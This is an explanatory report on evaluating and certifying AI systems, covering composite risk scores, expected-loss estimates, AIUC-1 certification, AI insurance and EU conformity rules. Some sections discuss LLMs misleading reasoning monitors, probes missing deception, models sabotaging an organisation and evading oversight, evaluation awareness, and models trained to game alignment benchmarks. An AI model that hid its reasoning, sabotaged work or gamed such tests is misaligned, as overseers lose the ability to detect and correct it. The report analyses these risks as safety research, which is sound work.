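This test suits outside validators because it needs only black-box access. It also comes close to showing applicants and regulators what they want to know, which is how the system would treat a similar person. But an explanation can help predict the system's decisions without describing how the system calculates them. The researchers also tested only yes-or-no decisions about short descriptions.

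### Current models and their internals

The evidence on the newest LLMs comes mostly from their developers. Davies and Bearman reviewed disclosures up to mid-October 2026 and found that no leading developer publishes a full set of faithfulness tests. OpenAI's results suggest that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less faithful than its predecessor's in some scenarios, and the model can complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Anthropic's audits still find unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in its more powerful models. Google DeepMind does not report such tests systematically. Because the companies measure faithfulness differently, their results do not show whose LLM reasons most faithfully.

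GPT-6 Astra is much better than earlier OpenAI models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. An LLM would probably need this ability to mislead a monitor deliberately, but having it does not mean that GPT-6 Astra hides anything.

Examining a model's internals could help when its explanations are unreliable. Young cites work that looked there for signs of whether an answer was correct that were missing from the written reasoning. But a probe may miss kinds of deception it was not trained on, as Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors did. For now, a probe can give an outside validator a list of answers to investigate, but finding nothing suspicious does not show that the stated reasoning is faithful.

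Validators often need something more basic, the model's raw reasoning. Many developers show customers only a summary or the final answer, and a validator who sees only these cannot repeat the developer's own tests. Davies and Bearman therefore want developers to give qualified outsiders the full reasoning text and enough detail about the model's design to check whether it still has to write its reasoning down.

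## Combining results into one risk score

A full validation can produce dozens of results for accuracy, robustness, fairness and explanations, but many buyers want a single grade. A composite score combines several metrics into one number or grade using a fixed formula. Whoever writes the formula must choose scales, weights and cut-offs, and any of these choices can change which system looks better.

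### Scales, weights and cut-offs

Metrics come in different units, so the validator first puts them on a common scale, usually from 0 (worst) to 1 (best):

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{worst} - x}{\text{worst} - \text{best}}$$

Here *x* is the measured value, and "worst" and "best" are the two ends of the scale. Suppose a chatbot leaks private data in 2% of tests, and the best possible value is zero. The chatbot scores 0.98 if the worst value on the scale is 100%, but 0.50 if it is 4%. A validator could set the worst value to the result of the worst product tested. If that product leaked data in 4% of tests, and a new competitor then leaked it in 10%, the chatbot's score would rise from 0.50 to 0.80 without any change in the chatbot.

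The validator then weights the scores. The table compares two systems with equal weights.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Consistency | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Protection of private data | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| **Average** | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| **Geometric mean** | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| **Minimum** | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The averages are equal, although only system A has a serious weakness. If private data has a weight of *w* and the other two metrics share the rest equally, system A scores 0.95 − 0.45*w*, while system B always scores 0.80. System A therefore scores higher whenever *w* is below one-third, so a vendor that can influence the weights may be able to choose which system scores higher.

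Cut-offs then turn the combined score into a grade. Suppose a score of 0.80 or more earns a "good". If system B's true scores are all 0.80 and the validator runs 100 tests for each metric, the measured average will usually fall between 0.75 and 0.85, so system B would earn a "good" only about half the time.

### Averages, minimums and separate scores

Averaging assumes that strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. That is reasonable if the scores measure similar things, such as answers to two equally common types of question. It makes less sense for system A, because its accuracy elsewhere does not help customers whose data leaks.

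A minimum rule grades a system by its lowest score. This exposes system A's weakness but ignores every improvement outside the weakest area. The minimum also tends to be too low when there are many categories. If a system's true score is 0.80 in each of 12 categories and the validator runs 100 tests in each, the lowest measured score will average about 0.73 through chance alone. The geometric mean (here the cube root of the product of the three scores) is a compromise that penalises uneven scores only mildly.

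Listing the scores separately avoids these problems and lets each buyer apply its own priorities. A company whose chatbot never handles private data could sensibly prefer system A. But a buyer comparing 20 products on eight measures would have 160 numbers to weigh, and would probably combine them informally. With a published formula, other people can at least criticise the weights.

This is the main argument for summary grades. Peter Mattson, president of the AI benchmarking organisation MLCommons, argued in KMWorld's *MLCommons introduces AILuminate an important benchmark to measure the safety of LLMs* that companies "have no standardized way of evaluating product safety". In AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), he also stressed the need for grades that a non-expert can understand. A buyer can get most of the benefit of a summary grade by setting a minimum for each essential measure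 and using the average only to rank the products that pass. A minimum of 0.70 for private data would exclude system A regardless of its average.

### AILuminate's grades

MLCommons publishes AILuminate, a benchmark that tests how often a general-purpose chatbot gives unacceptable answers to hazardous prompts. *AILuminate* lists 12 hazard categories, including violent crimes, self-harm, privacy and specialised advice. MLCommons has over 24,000 prompts in each language. It publishes half for practice and keeps the other half private for the official test. A group of LLMs flags the answers that break the rules.

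Most of the grades compare the chatbot with a reference system, which MLCommons builds from the two best-performing openly available models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The last two columns of the table show what the grades would mean for two invented reference systems.

| Grade | Share of violating answers | Reference violates 2% | Reference violates 0.5% |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
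| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times the reference | Below 1% | Below 0.25% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference | 1–3% | 0.25–0.75% |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference | Above 3% | Above 0.75% |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference | Above 6% | Above 1.5% |

A chatbot with 0.8% violating answers would be rated "Very Good" against the first reference but only "Fair" against the second. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes "Good" as a competitive level of safety given the present state of the art. A "Good" rating therefore does not mean that a chatbot is safe enough for a particular use.

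Only "Excellent" has a fixed limit, and that limit is hard to verify for a single hazard. If the 12,000 private prompts are spread evenly, each hazard has 1,000, so a chatbot needs a perfect record to stay below 0.1%. Even then, the 95% upper limit on its true rate would be about 0.3%. The chatbot would also lose the grade if the graders wrongly flagged a single response.

The overall grade can also conceal a serious weakness. Suppose a chatbot breaks the rules in 10% of answers about self-harm and never in the other 11 categories, so its overall rate is 0.83%. If the reference had a 2% rate both overall and for self-harm, MLCommons would grade the chatbot "Very Good" overall and "Poor" on self-harm. MLCommons lets a company advertise the overall grade alone, provided that it names the system, language, benchmark version and date of retrieval. That is more detail than Armilla's public summaries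 gave, but a buyer should still look up the grade for each hazard.

MLCommons acknowledges that the benchmark tests one prompt and one answer at a time, so it can miss harm that develops over a longer conversation. The benchmark excludes bias for that reason. AIwire adds that answers vary from run to run, which makes the results considerably uncertain.

In mid-2026 the safety benchmark was still at version 1.0, with results in English and French. A separate jailbreak benchmark was at draft version 0.5. It measures how much worse a system behaves under attack than on ordinary hazardous prompts. MLCommons removes the systems' names from the draft results, so buyers cannot use them to choose between products.

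### NIST's tree of scores

NIST's Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx) measures whether an AI system keeps working as users expect in different real-world settings. It gives separate results for dimensions such as safety and fairness instead of a single number. NIST describes these results as the top of a tree, with individual answers from users and trained annotators at the bottom and each higher level summarising the one below it. Readers can trace a poor result down to the answers that caused it.

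NIST's worked example covers fairness and bias, with higher numbers apparently meaning more risk.

| | Users | Annotators | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Field testing (ordinary use) | 0.375 | 0.533 | 0.454 |
| Red teaming (deliberate attacks) | 0.875 | 0.800 | 0.838 |

NIST takes the higher of the two averages, 0.838, as the result for this dimension. Averaging the two would give 0.646, because the mild results from ordinary use would partly offset the bad results from the attacks. The other three dimensions in the example have scores of 0.333, 0.35 and 0.6, and NIST reports all four scores separately instead of averaging them to 0.53.

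Because readers can see the whole tree, they can also find arithmetic errors that the final score alone would not reveal. In the red-teaming branch, three users answered one question with 4, 4 and 3, but NIST used a median of 3 instead of 4. With the correct median, the red-teaming score would be 0.90.

In August 2026, NIST released a draft of a more flexible method, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). Each organisation assembles its own set of tests to suit its goals. NIST did not say in the announcement whether the method replaces CoRIx. Customised tests should fit each use better, but they will probably make it harder to compare products tested by different organisations.

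### aiXamine's averages

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform from the Qatar Computing Research Institute that combines over 40 tests of LLMs. The platform groups the tests into eight areas, such as privacy, hallucination and resistance to attack, and reports an average for each area. By April 2025 the team had tested more than 50 LLMs.

The tests vary widely in size. The area for resistance to attack contains one test with 576 prompts and another with 38,054. If an LLM scores 50% on the small test and 90% on the large one, the simple average is 70%, but the LLM passes 89% of all the prompts. In the simple average, each prompt in the small test counts about 66 times as much as one in the large test. That may be right if the small test covers something important, but the number of prompts doesn't measure importance.

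The tests also use different metrics, and putting these on the same scale does not give them the same meaning. Most measure the share of acceptable answers, but one privacy test measures the correlation between the LLM's judgements and people's. A correlation of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of the judgements were right, even if a report shows both as "80%".

Some areas reward opposite behaviour. An LLM that says it does not know passes in the hallucination area but fails in the excessive refusal area. An LLM that refused everything would score 100% on refusing harmful requests and 0% on answering harmless ones. Its average would be 50%, the same as for an LLM that got half of each right. Deniz and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the areas separately. They found, for example, that Gemini 2.0 did well overall but was weak on privacy, especially when its instructions did not include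 a privacy policy.

### From a test score to an expected loss

None of these scores is a risk. Risk also depends on how often people use the system and how much harm each failure causes. The simplest way to combine them is an expected loss:

$$\text{expected loss} = p \times N \times c$$

Here *p* is the probability of failure in use, *N* is the number of uses, and *c* is the average cost of a failure. If a bank's chatbot fails three of 3,000 tests, the validation supplies a *p* of 0.001, and the bank has to estimate *N* and *c*.

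| | Best estimate | Plausible range | Basis |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Failure rate | 0.1% | 0.02–0.29% | Test results |
| Conversations a year | 2 million | 1–4 million | Sales forecast |
| Average cost of a failure | $50 | $10–$250 | Judgement |

The best estimate is 2,000 failures and a loss of $100,000 a year. Using all the lowest values gives $2,000, and using all the highest gives $2.9 million. Those extremes are unlikely to coincide if the errors are independent, so it is more realistic to combine the ranges on a logarithmic scale, where the squares of their half-widths add up:

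$$h = \sqrt{1.33^2 + 0.69^2 + 1.61^2} \approx 2.2$$

The combined range then extends by a factor of e²·², or about nine, on either side of its midpoint, from roughly $8,500 to $700,000. Even if further tests established that the failure rate was exactly 0.1%, the range would still be about $17,000 to $580,000. The bank would learn more from studying what its past mistakes had cost than from more testing.

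Even this range assumes that the tests resemble real conversations. The same test score can also correspond to very different risks, depending on how the chatbot is used. If staff asked the chatbot only 5,000 internal questions a year, the expected loss would be $250.

Multiplying averages can also understate the expected loss when failures are more common in costly cases. Suppose 90% of conversations are simple, with a failure rate of 0.05% and a cost of $10 per failure. The other 10% are complex, with a failure rate of 0.55% and a cost of $410 per failure. Averaged over all conversations, the failure rate is still 0.1% and the cost is still $50, but the expected loss is $460,000 instead of $100,000. A validator can prevent this mistake by reporting failure rates separately for simple and complex cases.

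### Risk matrices

Many organisations skip the multiplication and use a risk matrix, a grid with bands of probability along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each cell has a rating, such as low, medium or high. Louis Anthony Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that these grids can rank risks in the wrong order.

Suppose "medium" probability means 10% to 50% a year, and "medium" severity means $100,000 to $1 million. A risk with an 11% chance of costing $110,000 is medium on both, with an expected loss of $12,100 a year. A risk with a 9% chance of costing $990,000 is low on probability and medium on severity, so it gets a lower rating, although its expected loss is $89,100 a year. Even among risks rated medium on both, expected annual losses can range from $10,000 to $500,000.

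The ratings can be worse than random when frequent failures are mild and severe ones are rare, as they often are with software. In one of Cox's examples, probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, count as high above 0.5, and add up to 0.75 for every risk. A risk with a probability of 0.40 and a severity of 0.35 is low on both, so it is rated low. A risk with a probability of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 is high on probability, so it is rated medium. However, the expected loss is 0.14 for the first risk and 0.065 for the second. Every risk rated medium in this example is smaller than every risk rated low.

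A matrix may still help staff discuss what could go wrong, and precise-looking estimates of expected loss can be guesses too. But a dollar estimate shows which numbers someone guessed, so another person can change them and see how the estimate changes.

### Rare disasters

Two systems with the same expected loss can present different dangers. Suppose one causes a thousand $100 losses every year, while the other has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a single $100 million loss. Both have an expected loss of $100,000 a year. A company with $20 million in reserves could easily cover the first system's losses, but the second system could bankrupt it.

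The estimate for the second system is also much less reliable. If the true chance of disaster were one in 100, the system's expected loss would be $1 million a year, but the company would have a 90% chance of seeing no disaster in ten years. Reporting the loss in a bad year as well as an average one may not help, because the loss that a company would exceed in only one year in 100 is zero for a disaster with a one-in-1,000 chance. The company has to describe the disaster itself, and ask what would have to go wrong and whether the company could survive it.

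### A risk that nobody could count

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) considered "misalignment in high-stakes settings", which includes the possibility that an LLM with wide access to an organisation's systems would sabotage the organisation's work. Anthropic concluded that the catastrophic risk was low. Its previous rating was "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

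No past catastrophes of this kind exist from which to calculate a failure rate, so Anthropic made a series of claims and rated them in words. For example, it judged the expected harm from known misalignment to be low, and it judged unknown misalignment that was both severe and pervasive to be very unlikely. Much of the argument depends on a further claim that the models are unlikely to be good at evading oversight, because finding no sign of sabotage is reassuring only if a model could not have hidden it.

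That dependence makes the claims hard to combine. Suppose testing and monitoring each have a 1% chance of missing a dangerous model. If their failures are independent, both would miss it one time in 10,000. But if they would fail for the same reason, because the model can conceal its aims, both would miss it about one time in 100. Anthropic acknowledged that its models might be better at evading oversight, and more aware of being tested, than it believed.

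METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026. The main reason was that the models' capabilities were still limited, not that Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. That reason will weaken as models improve.

Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A "low" result is weak evidence if the method often misses high risk. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and the company's method gives a "low" result 95% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. A "low" result should then reduce the evaluator's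 estimate only to about 7%. If the method gave a "low" result just 5% of the time when the risk was high, the estimate would fall to about 0.6%.

Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report led METR's reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report, because METR began it before Anthropic offered METR's staff the wider access of embedded evaluators. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither.

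METR has reached similarly mixed conclusions about other Anthropic reports. In March, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how well its alignment tests would detect a problem, given the risk of evaluation awareness. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

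METR had much more access for the November review, including extensive non-public data, but the review still required judgement. METR reports that much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra points out that training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. If so, a composite score that included the benchmarks would improve while the risk stayed the same.

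## What a certificate covers and who stands behind it

A buyer may see only the certificate from a validation, not the scores behind it. To judge the certificate's value, the buyer needs to know exactly what the validator tested and whether customers still use the system it tested. It also helps to know who earned money from the certificate and who will pay if the system fails.

### Reading a certificate

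Suppose a bank is considering a certified assistant for its mortgage customers. The table compares a vague certificate with a useful one.

| Detail | Vague | Useful |
|---|---|---|
| System | "Our AI assistant" | Assistant 4.2, with the exact version of the LLM |
| Configuration | Not given | Prompt of 3 March, safety filter on |
| Tools | Not given | Can read balances, cannot send payments |
| Intended use | "Customer service" | Mortgage questions in English |
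| Dates | "Certified" | Tested in March 2026, expires in March 2027 |
| Requirements | "Meets AI standards" | Name and version of the standard |

The list of tools is easy to overlook, but tools can change the risk even when the LLM is the same. An assistant that can only read balances may mislead a customer, while one that can send payments may also lose the customer's money.

Public listings often leave out most of this. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025) describes a sales-coaching product certified under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. It gives the standard's version and a date in July 2025, but no model version, tools or expiry date. AIUC-1 certificates last 12 months, so this one would have expired in July 2026 unless Alpharun renewed it.

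A certificate may also cover the company instead of the product. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers an organisation's AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and reviews that control its use of AI. An auditor might check whether managers review incidents and keep records, but would not measure how often the company's chatbot gives wrong answers. A company could therefore hold this certificate while its chatbot failed in 5% of conversations, if it had a working process for finding and handling the failures. A product can also pass every test even though its developer has no plan for checking the next version. The cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, advises buyers to look for both kinds of certificate.

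Under the established system for ISO/IEC 42001, outside organisations accredit the bodies that issue the certificates. A separate standard, listed in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), sets requirements for those bodies. A certificate runs on a three-year cycle with an audit every year, according to Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, a guide on ElevenLabs' website.

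### When the system changes

Suppose the mortgage assistant passes 3,000 independent tests in March, which puts the 95% upper limit on its failure rate at 0.1%. In April the vendor switches to a new version of the LLM, in May the bank rewrites the prompt, and in June the bank adds a tool that sends payments. The limit applies only to the March system. The changes may have been harmless, or even improvements, but the bank would need new tests to show that.

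How much to retest depends on the change. A new LLM can affect any answer, so the validator should repeat the whole evaluation, preferably with fresh questions. Rewriting the prompt can have similarly wide effects. A new payment tool needs new test cases, because none of the old ones checked whether the bank's assistant pays the right person.

Regular retesting limits how old the evidence can get. But if the vendor updates the LLM every month, quarterly tests will cover only four of the year's 12 versions. A good certificate would therefore also list the changes that require a new test before the next scheduled one.

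Between tests, the bank can monitor the assistant in use. For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops for NIST. They explain that tests before release are mostly run in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce everything that happens in real use. They divide monitoring into six categories, shown here with examples for the bank's assistant.

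| Category | What the bank might check |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether answers about fees are still correct |
| Operations | Whether the service stays available |
| Human factors | Whether customers understand the answers |
| Security | Whether attackers are getting past the safeguards |
| Compliance | Whether records and disclosures meet the law |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether more customers are falling into debt |

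Suppose a bank has 200,000 conversations a month, and staff grade 1,000 of them at random and investigate if they find five or more failures. If the failure rate rose from 0.1% to 1%, they would have a 97% chance of noticing in the first month. If it stayed at 0.1%, they would have a false alarm in fewer than one month in 200. But by the time staff noticed the rise, about 2,000 conversations would already have failed. Monitoring can reduce how long a bad update stays in use, but it can't replace testing the update before release.

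Monitoring is also less settled than testing. Participants in NIST's workshops described a lack of trusted standards for it, and one said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Reading customers' conversations may infringe their privacy, and a company's privacy commitments may prevent it from sharing logs with an outside validator. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that standards written today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year. A promise of "continuous monitoring" is therefore of little use to a buyer unless the certifier explains what staff measure, how often, and which results would suspend the certificate.

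### How AIUC-1 works

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents that is meant to keep up with changing systems through frequent testing. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched publicly in July 2025, publishes the standard and sells insurance for agents that meet it. Limebear counts 51 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. The requirements are broken down into 130 more specific controls. Half of these are mandatory, and the rest depend on what the agent does, so a voice agent must undergo tests that a text-only agent does not.

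Certification usually takes four to eight weeks:

1. The client and AIUC agree on the scope and look for gaps in the client's policies and safeguards.
2. The client closes the gaps. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC's own team helps with this.
3. AIUC runs thousands of hostile simulations against the system in production. It looks for false statements, leaks of private data, unsafe use of tools and vulnerability to prompt injection, among other faults.
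4. An accredited auditor examines the evidence.

The certificate lasts 12 months. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and an auditor reviews the other controls every year.

Schellman, a compliance firm, became the first authorised auditor in February. According to Schellman (2026), AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects evidence and writes the report. Limebear, however, says the auditor decides whether to issue the certificate. If Schellman's account is right, AIUC decides whether to certify a company to which it may then sell insurance.

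One strength of the scheme is that AIUC tests the system customers use, not a demonstration copy. Sensiba, a provisionally accredited auditor, says auditors must also review production code, configuration and logs, which gives them much more than black-box access.

Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) points out that the test scenarios include many versions of the same attack, so the number of scenarios overstates the number of independent tests. Some requirements may also involve little testing. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* summarizes the controls on catastrophic misuse as asking companies to "implement or document" guardrails, so paperwork might be enough. Mindgard also found no published procedure for an agent that fails a quarterly test. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

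TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that ElevenLabs became the first company with an AIUC-1-backed policy for voice agents in February 2026. More than three million voice agents run on its platform, but the platform's certificate does not certify each of them. ElevenLabs describes agents built there as "up to 75% of the way towards certification". Immobiliare.it, an Italian property website, certified its voice agent in four weeks and needed less than two hours of engineering time to set up the tests. That speed may reflect either the protection the platform already provides or a lax certification scheme, and outsiders need the test results to tell which.

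### One firm in several roles

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who argues that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. AIUC also helps clients prepare for its own tests, so it is partly checking its own advice. ElevenLabs, an AIUC client, contributes to the requirements for voice agents.

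AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the client decides which agent to submit and with which tools. A company with ten agents could certify the safest one and display the badge to users of the other nine. The client also picks the auditor. Zeltser warns that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already threatened the credibility of SOC 2, an older kind of security report that AIUC takes as a model.

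The closest precedent Zeltser cites is the credit rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them, which contributed to inflated ratings. An agency that was too strict risked losing customers to a competitor, and an AIUC-1 auditor faces the same pressure.

AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This is a real difference from the rating agencies, which collected their fees whether or not a bond defaulted. But the strength of the incentive depends on who pays the claims. Mindgard cites media reports that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. A partner insurer pays the claims, while AIUC earns a commission on premiums and may receive a share of the profits.

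The table shows how such a deal could work, using invented terms. The certifier receives 20% of premiums and 10% of any profit. Lax certification brings in more clients but also more claims.

| | Strict | Lax |
|---|---:|---:|
| Policies at $50,000 each | 100 | 125 |
| Premiums | $5 million | $6.25 million |
| Certifier's commission | $1 million | $1.25 million |
| Claims | $2 million | $5 million |
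| Profit | $2 million | $0 |
| Certifier's share of profit | $200,000 | $0 |
| **Certifier's total** | $1.2 million | $1.25 million |
| **Left for the insurer** | $1.8 million | $0 |

In this example, the certifier earns slightly more by being lax, while the insurer loses its whole profit. The insurer would presumably notice and could end the arrangement, so claims can still hurt the certifier, but only late and indirectly. With a larger share of the profits, the certifier would earn more by being strict.

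The 2008 financial crisis is also evidence against the founders' reply. The insurer AIG sold protection on mortgage securities with its own money at stake, and still needed a government rescue. Having to pay for losses encourages insurers to be careful about losses that occur every year. It works less well for rare failures that affect many policies at once, and AI agents may produce such failures if thousands of them share an LLM.

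AIUC could help settle the argument by publishing how many applicants fail and how often certified agents lead to claims. The criticism describes a real incentive, but it does not show that AIUC has certified an unsafe agent.

LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* raises the same objection to laws under which AI developers would choose and pay their certifiers. It proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, so that insurers would lose their own money if they underestimated the risk. That would be a stronger safeguard than a commission if the firm judging the risk also pays the claims.

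### What a warranty or policy promises

The issuer of a warranty or an insurance policy promises to pay money on stated terms if certain events occur, without promising that nothing will go wrong.

A performance warranty usually pays when a system falls below an agreed level. If a vendor guarantees that its model will catch 90% of fraudulent payments and it catches only 85%, the buyer receives the agreed sum without having to sue. A liability policy pays when somebody brings a claim against the policyholder, so it pays nothing if a chatbot gives wrong advice to customers who never find out.

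Armilla, whose public summaries of its tests left out sample sizes and pass thresholds, has moved from warranties to liability insurance. *Armilla AI*, published by Lloyd's, describes the firm as "dedicated solely to AI liability insurance". Its standalone policy, launched in April 2025, covers legal costs and liabilities from AI failures, according to the company's *Armilla Launches Affirmative AI Liability Insurance with Lloyd's Underwriter, Chaucer*. Armilla has since raised its maximum cover to $25 million and includes a certification of the client's system with each policy.

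This move probably weakens the link between a validation and a payout. A validator can test whether a model catches 90% of fraud, but not how many customers will sue or what a court will award.

Armilla is also both evaluator and underwriter. AgentInsured explains that a syndicate at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, bears the risk and would still have to pay if Armilla closed. That protects policyholders, but Armilla, like AIUC, is therefore judging risks that another company mostly bears.

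An insurance policy's terms can leave most of a loss uncovered. Suppose a policy pays at most $1 million a year, and the policyholder pays the first $50,000 of each claim. If a wrong answer costs one customer $300,000, the insurer pays $250,000. If a faulty update costs 40 customers $300,000 each, the losses total $12 million, but the insurer pays only $1 million.

### AI exclusions and missing loss data

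Most business insurance policies predate generative AI, and insurers generally accept that their broad wording covers it. The insurer Chubb warns that policies vary considerably in how they treat losses involving AI.

Insurers are preparing to narrow this cover. More than 60 US property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The paper also cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests by April. A company could therefore buy a certified agent and find at its next renewal that its ordinary policy no longer covers the agent's mistakes.

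New insurance policies fill part of the gap. The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026, and Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. AIUC offers cover of up to $50 million, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. The start-up investor Y Combinator lists another company that plans to evaluate, certify and insure agents. The highest limits on such policies are $25 million to $50 million, according to CSIS, while some AI lawsuits involve billions. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds.

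Insurers are cautious largely because they have little data on losses. Suppose an insurer covers 200 companies for a year and receives no claims. The 95% upper limit on the yearly claim rate is then about 1.5%. If an average claim would cost $2 million, the expected cost per policy could be anywhere from almost nothing to $30,000. If all 200 companies use the same LLM, a single fault could cause many claims at once, so even $30,000 may be too low an upper limit.

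Technical tests can't fill this gap, because they don't show how often a wrong answer leads to a claim. Insurance Journal (2025) describes how AIUC ties the price and availability of cover to audit results. In Fortune (2025), AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist compares this to cheaper car insurance for drivers with airbags. But car insurers have records of millions of accidents, with and without airbags. Nobody has a comparable record for agents, so any discount for certification still rests mostly on judgement.

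Another problem, CSIS reports, is that insurers often cannot see which models their customers use, what they use them for, or whether the promised controls exist. A certificate based on an independent audit could establish all three, even without a reliable estimate of the failure rate. CSIS also recommends a national database of AI incidents, which would supply the missing data on losses over time. It notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature.

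### Conformity assessment in the European Union

AIUC-1 is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act will require a conformity assessment before a company can sell a high-risk AI system. The company must show that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy, robustness and human oversight. The assessment often does not involve a third party. *Article 43* of the Act sets out who may carry it out, and *Article 44* limits how long certificates last. The dates in the table come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026.

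| Type of system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from | Longest certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit scoring and most other listed uses | The provider itself | 2 December 2027 | None issued |
| Biometrics, such as remote face recognition | The provider or a notified body | 2 December 2027 | Four years |
| AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the rules for that product require | 2 August 2028 | Five years |

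A notified body is an outside organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out these assessments. For biometric systems, it examines the provider's quality management and technical documents. The provider may assess itself instead only if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications. European standards bodies write the harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission can adopt common specifications in their place.

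The EU's self-assessment rule covers much of the software that buyers most want an independent party to check. For example, the EU will let vendors assess their own hiring tools, while New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent audit of the same tools.

Following a harmonised standard also creates a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities will presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it does not. This makes compliance easier to demonstrate, but it does not show that the system will work well for a particular buyer. A private certificate can't replace the presumption. Mindgard notes that certification under AIUC-1 does not by itself demonstrate compliance with the Act.

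The rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. The EU postponed them because the standards were late and many countries had not yet set up the necessary authorities. Systems already on the market when the rules take effect will be exempt until their design changes significantly. A vendor that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027, before the rules apply, can therefore keep selling the same design without a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

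The Act also requires a provider to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Changes to a system that keeps learning in use are exempt if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment. This is sensible, since nobody could reassess such a system every day, but how much can change without a new assessment depends on how broadly the provider describes its plans. A notified body can suspend or withdraw a certificate if the system stops meeting the requirements, but four years is still a long time for software whose underlying model may change every few months.

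Conflicts of interest also remain, because a provider can usually choose its notified body. The amended Act removes that choice for some systems that the EU's AI Office supervises directly, such as certain products a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If one of these systems needs an outside assessment, the Commission assigns the work to a notified body, but the provider still pays.

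### What certification does to liability

A certificate does not normally transfer responsibility for harm to the certifier. If the bank's assistant gives a customer wrong advice, the customer can still bring a claim against the bank. The certificate may help the bank show that it took reasonable care, but probably not if the harm came from a payment tool that the validator never tested. The validator's report could count against the bank if it described a weakness that the bank ignored.

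Some US lawmakers want to give certificates more legal weight. LawAI describes a pilot scheme in Connecticut that lets the state approve up to five verification organisations. Certification by one of them would help a company in court without fully protecting it. California's SB 813 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private body, but the bill failed. Full protection would make a certifier's mistakes much more serious, because people harmed by a system it wrongly passed might have nobody to sue.

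Who pays for losses often depends more on the contract than on the certificate. CSIS notes that AI vendors cap their liability, which leaves the remaining risk with the companies that use their products, and ultimately with consumers. Suppose the bank pays its vendor $200,000 a year, and the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees. If the assistant causes $3 million in losses, the bank can recover at most $200,000 from the vendor. The other $2.8 million falls on the bank, its insurer or its customers, whether or not the assistant had a certificate.
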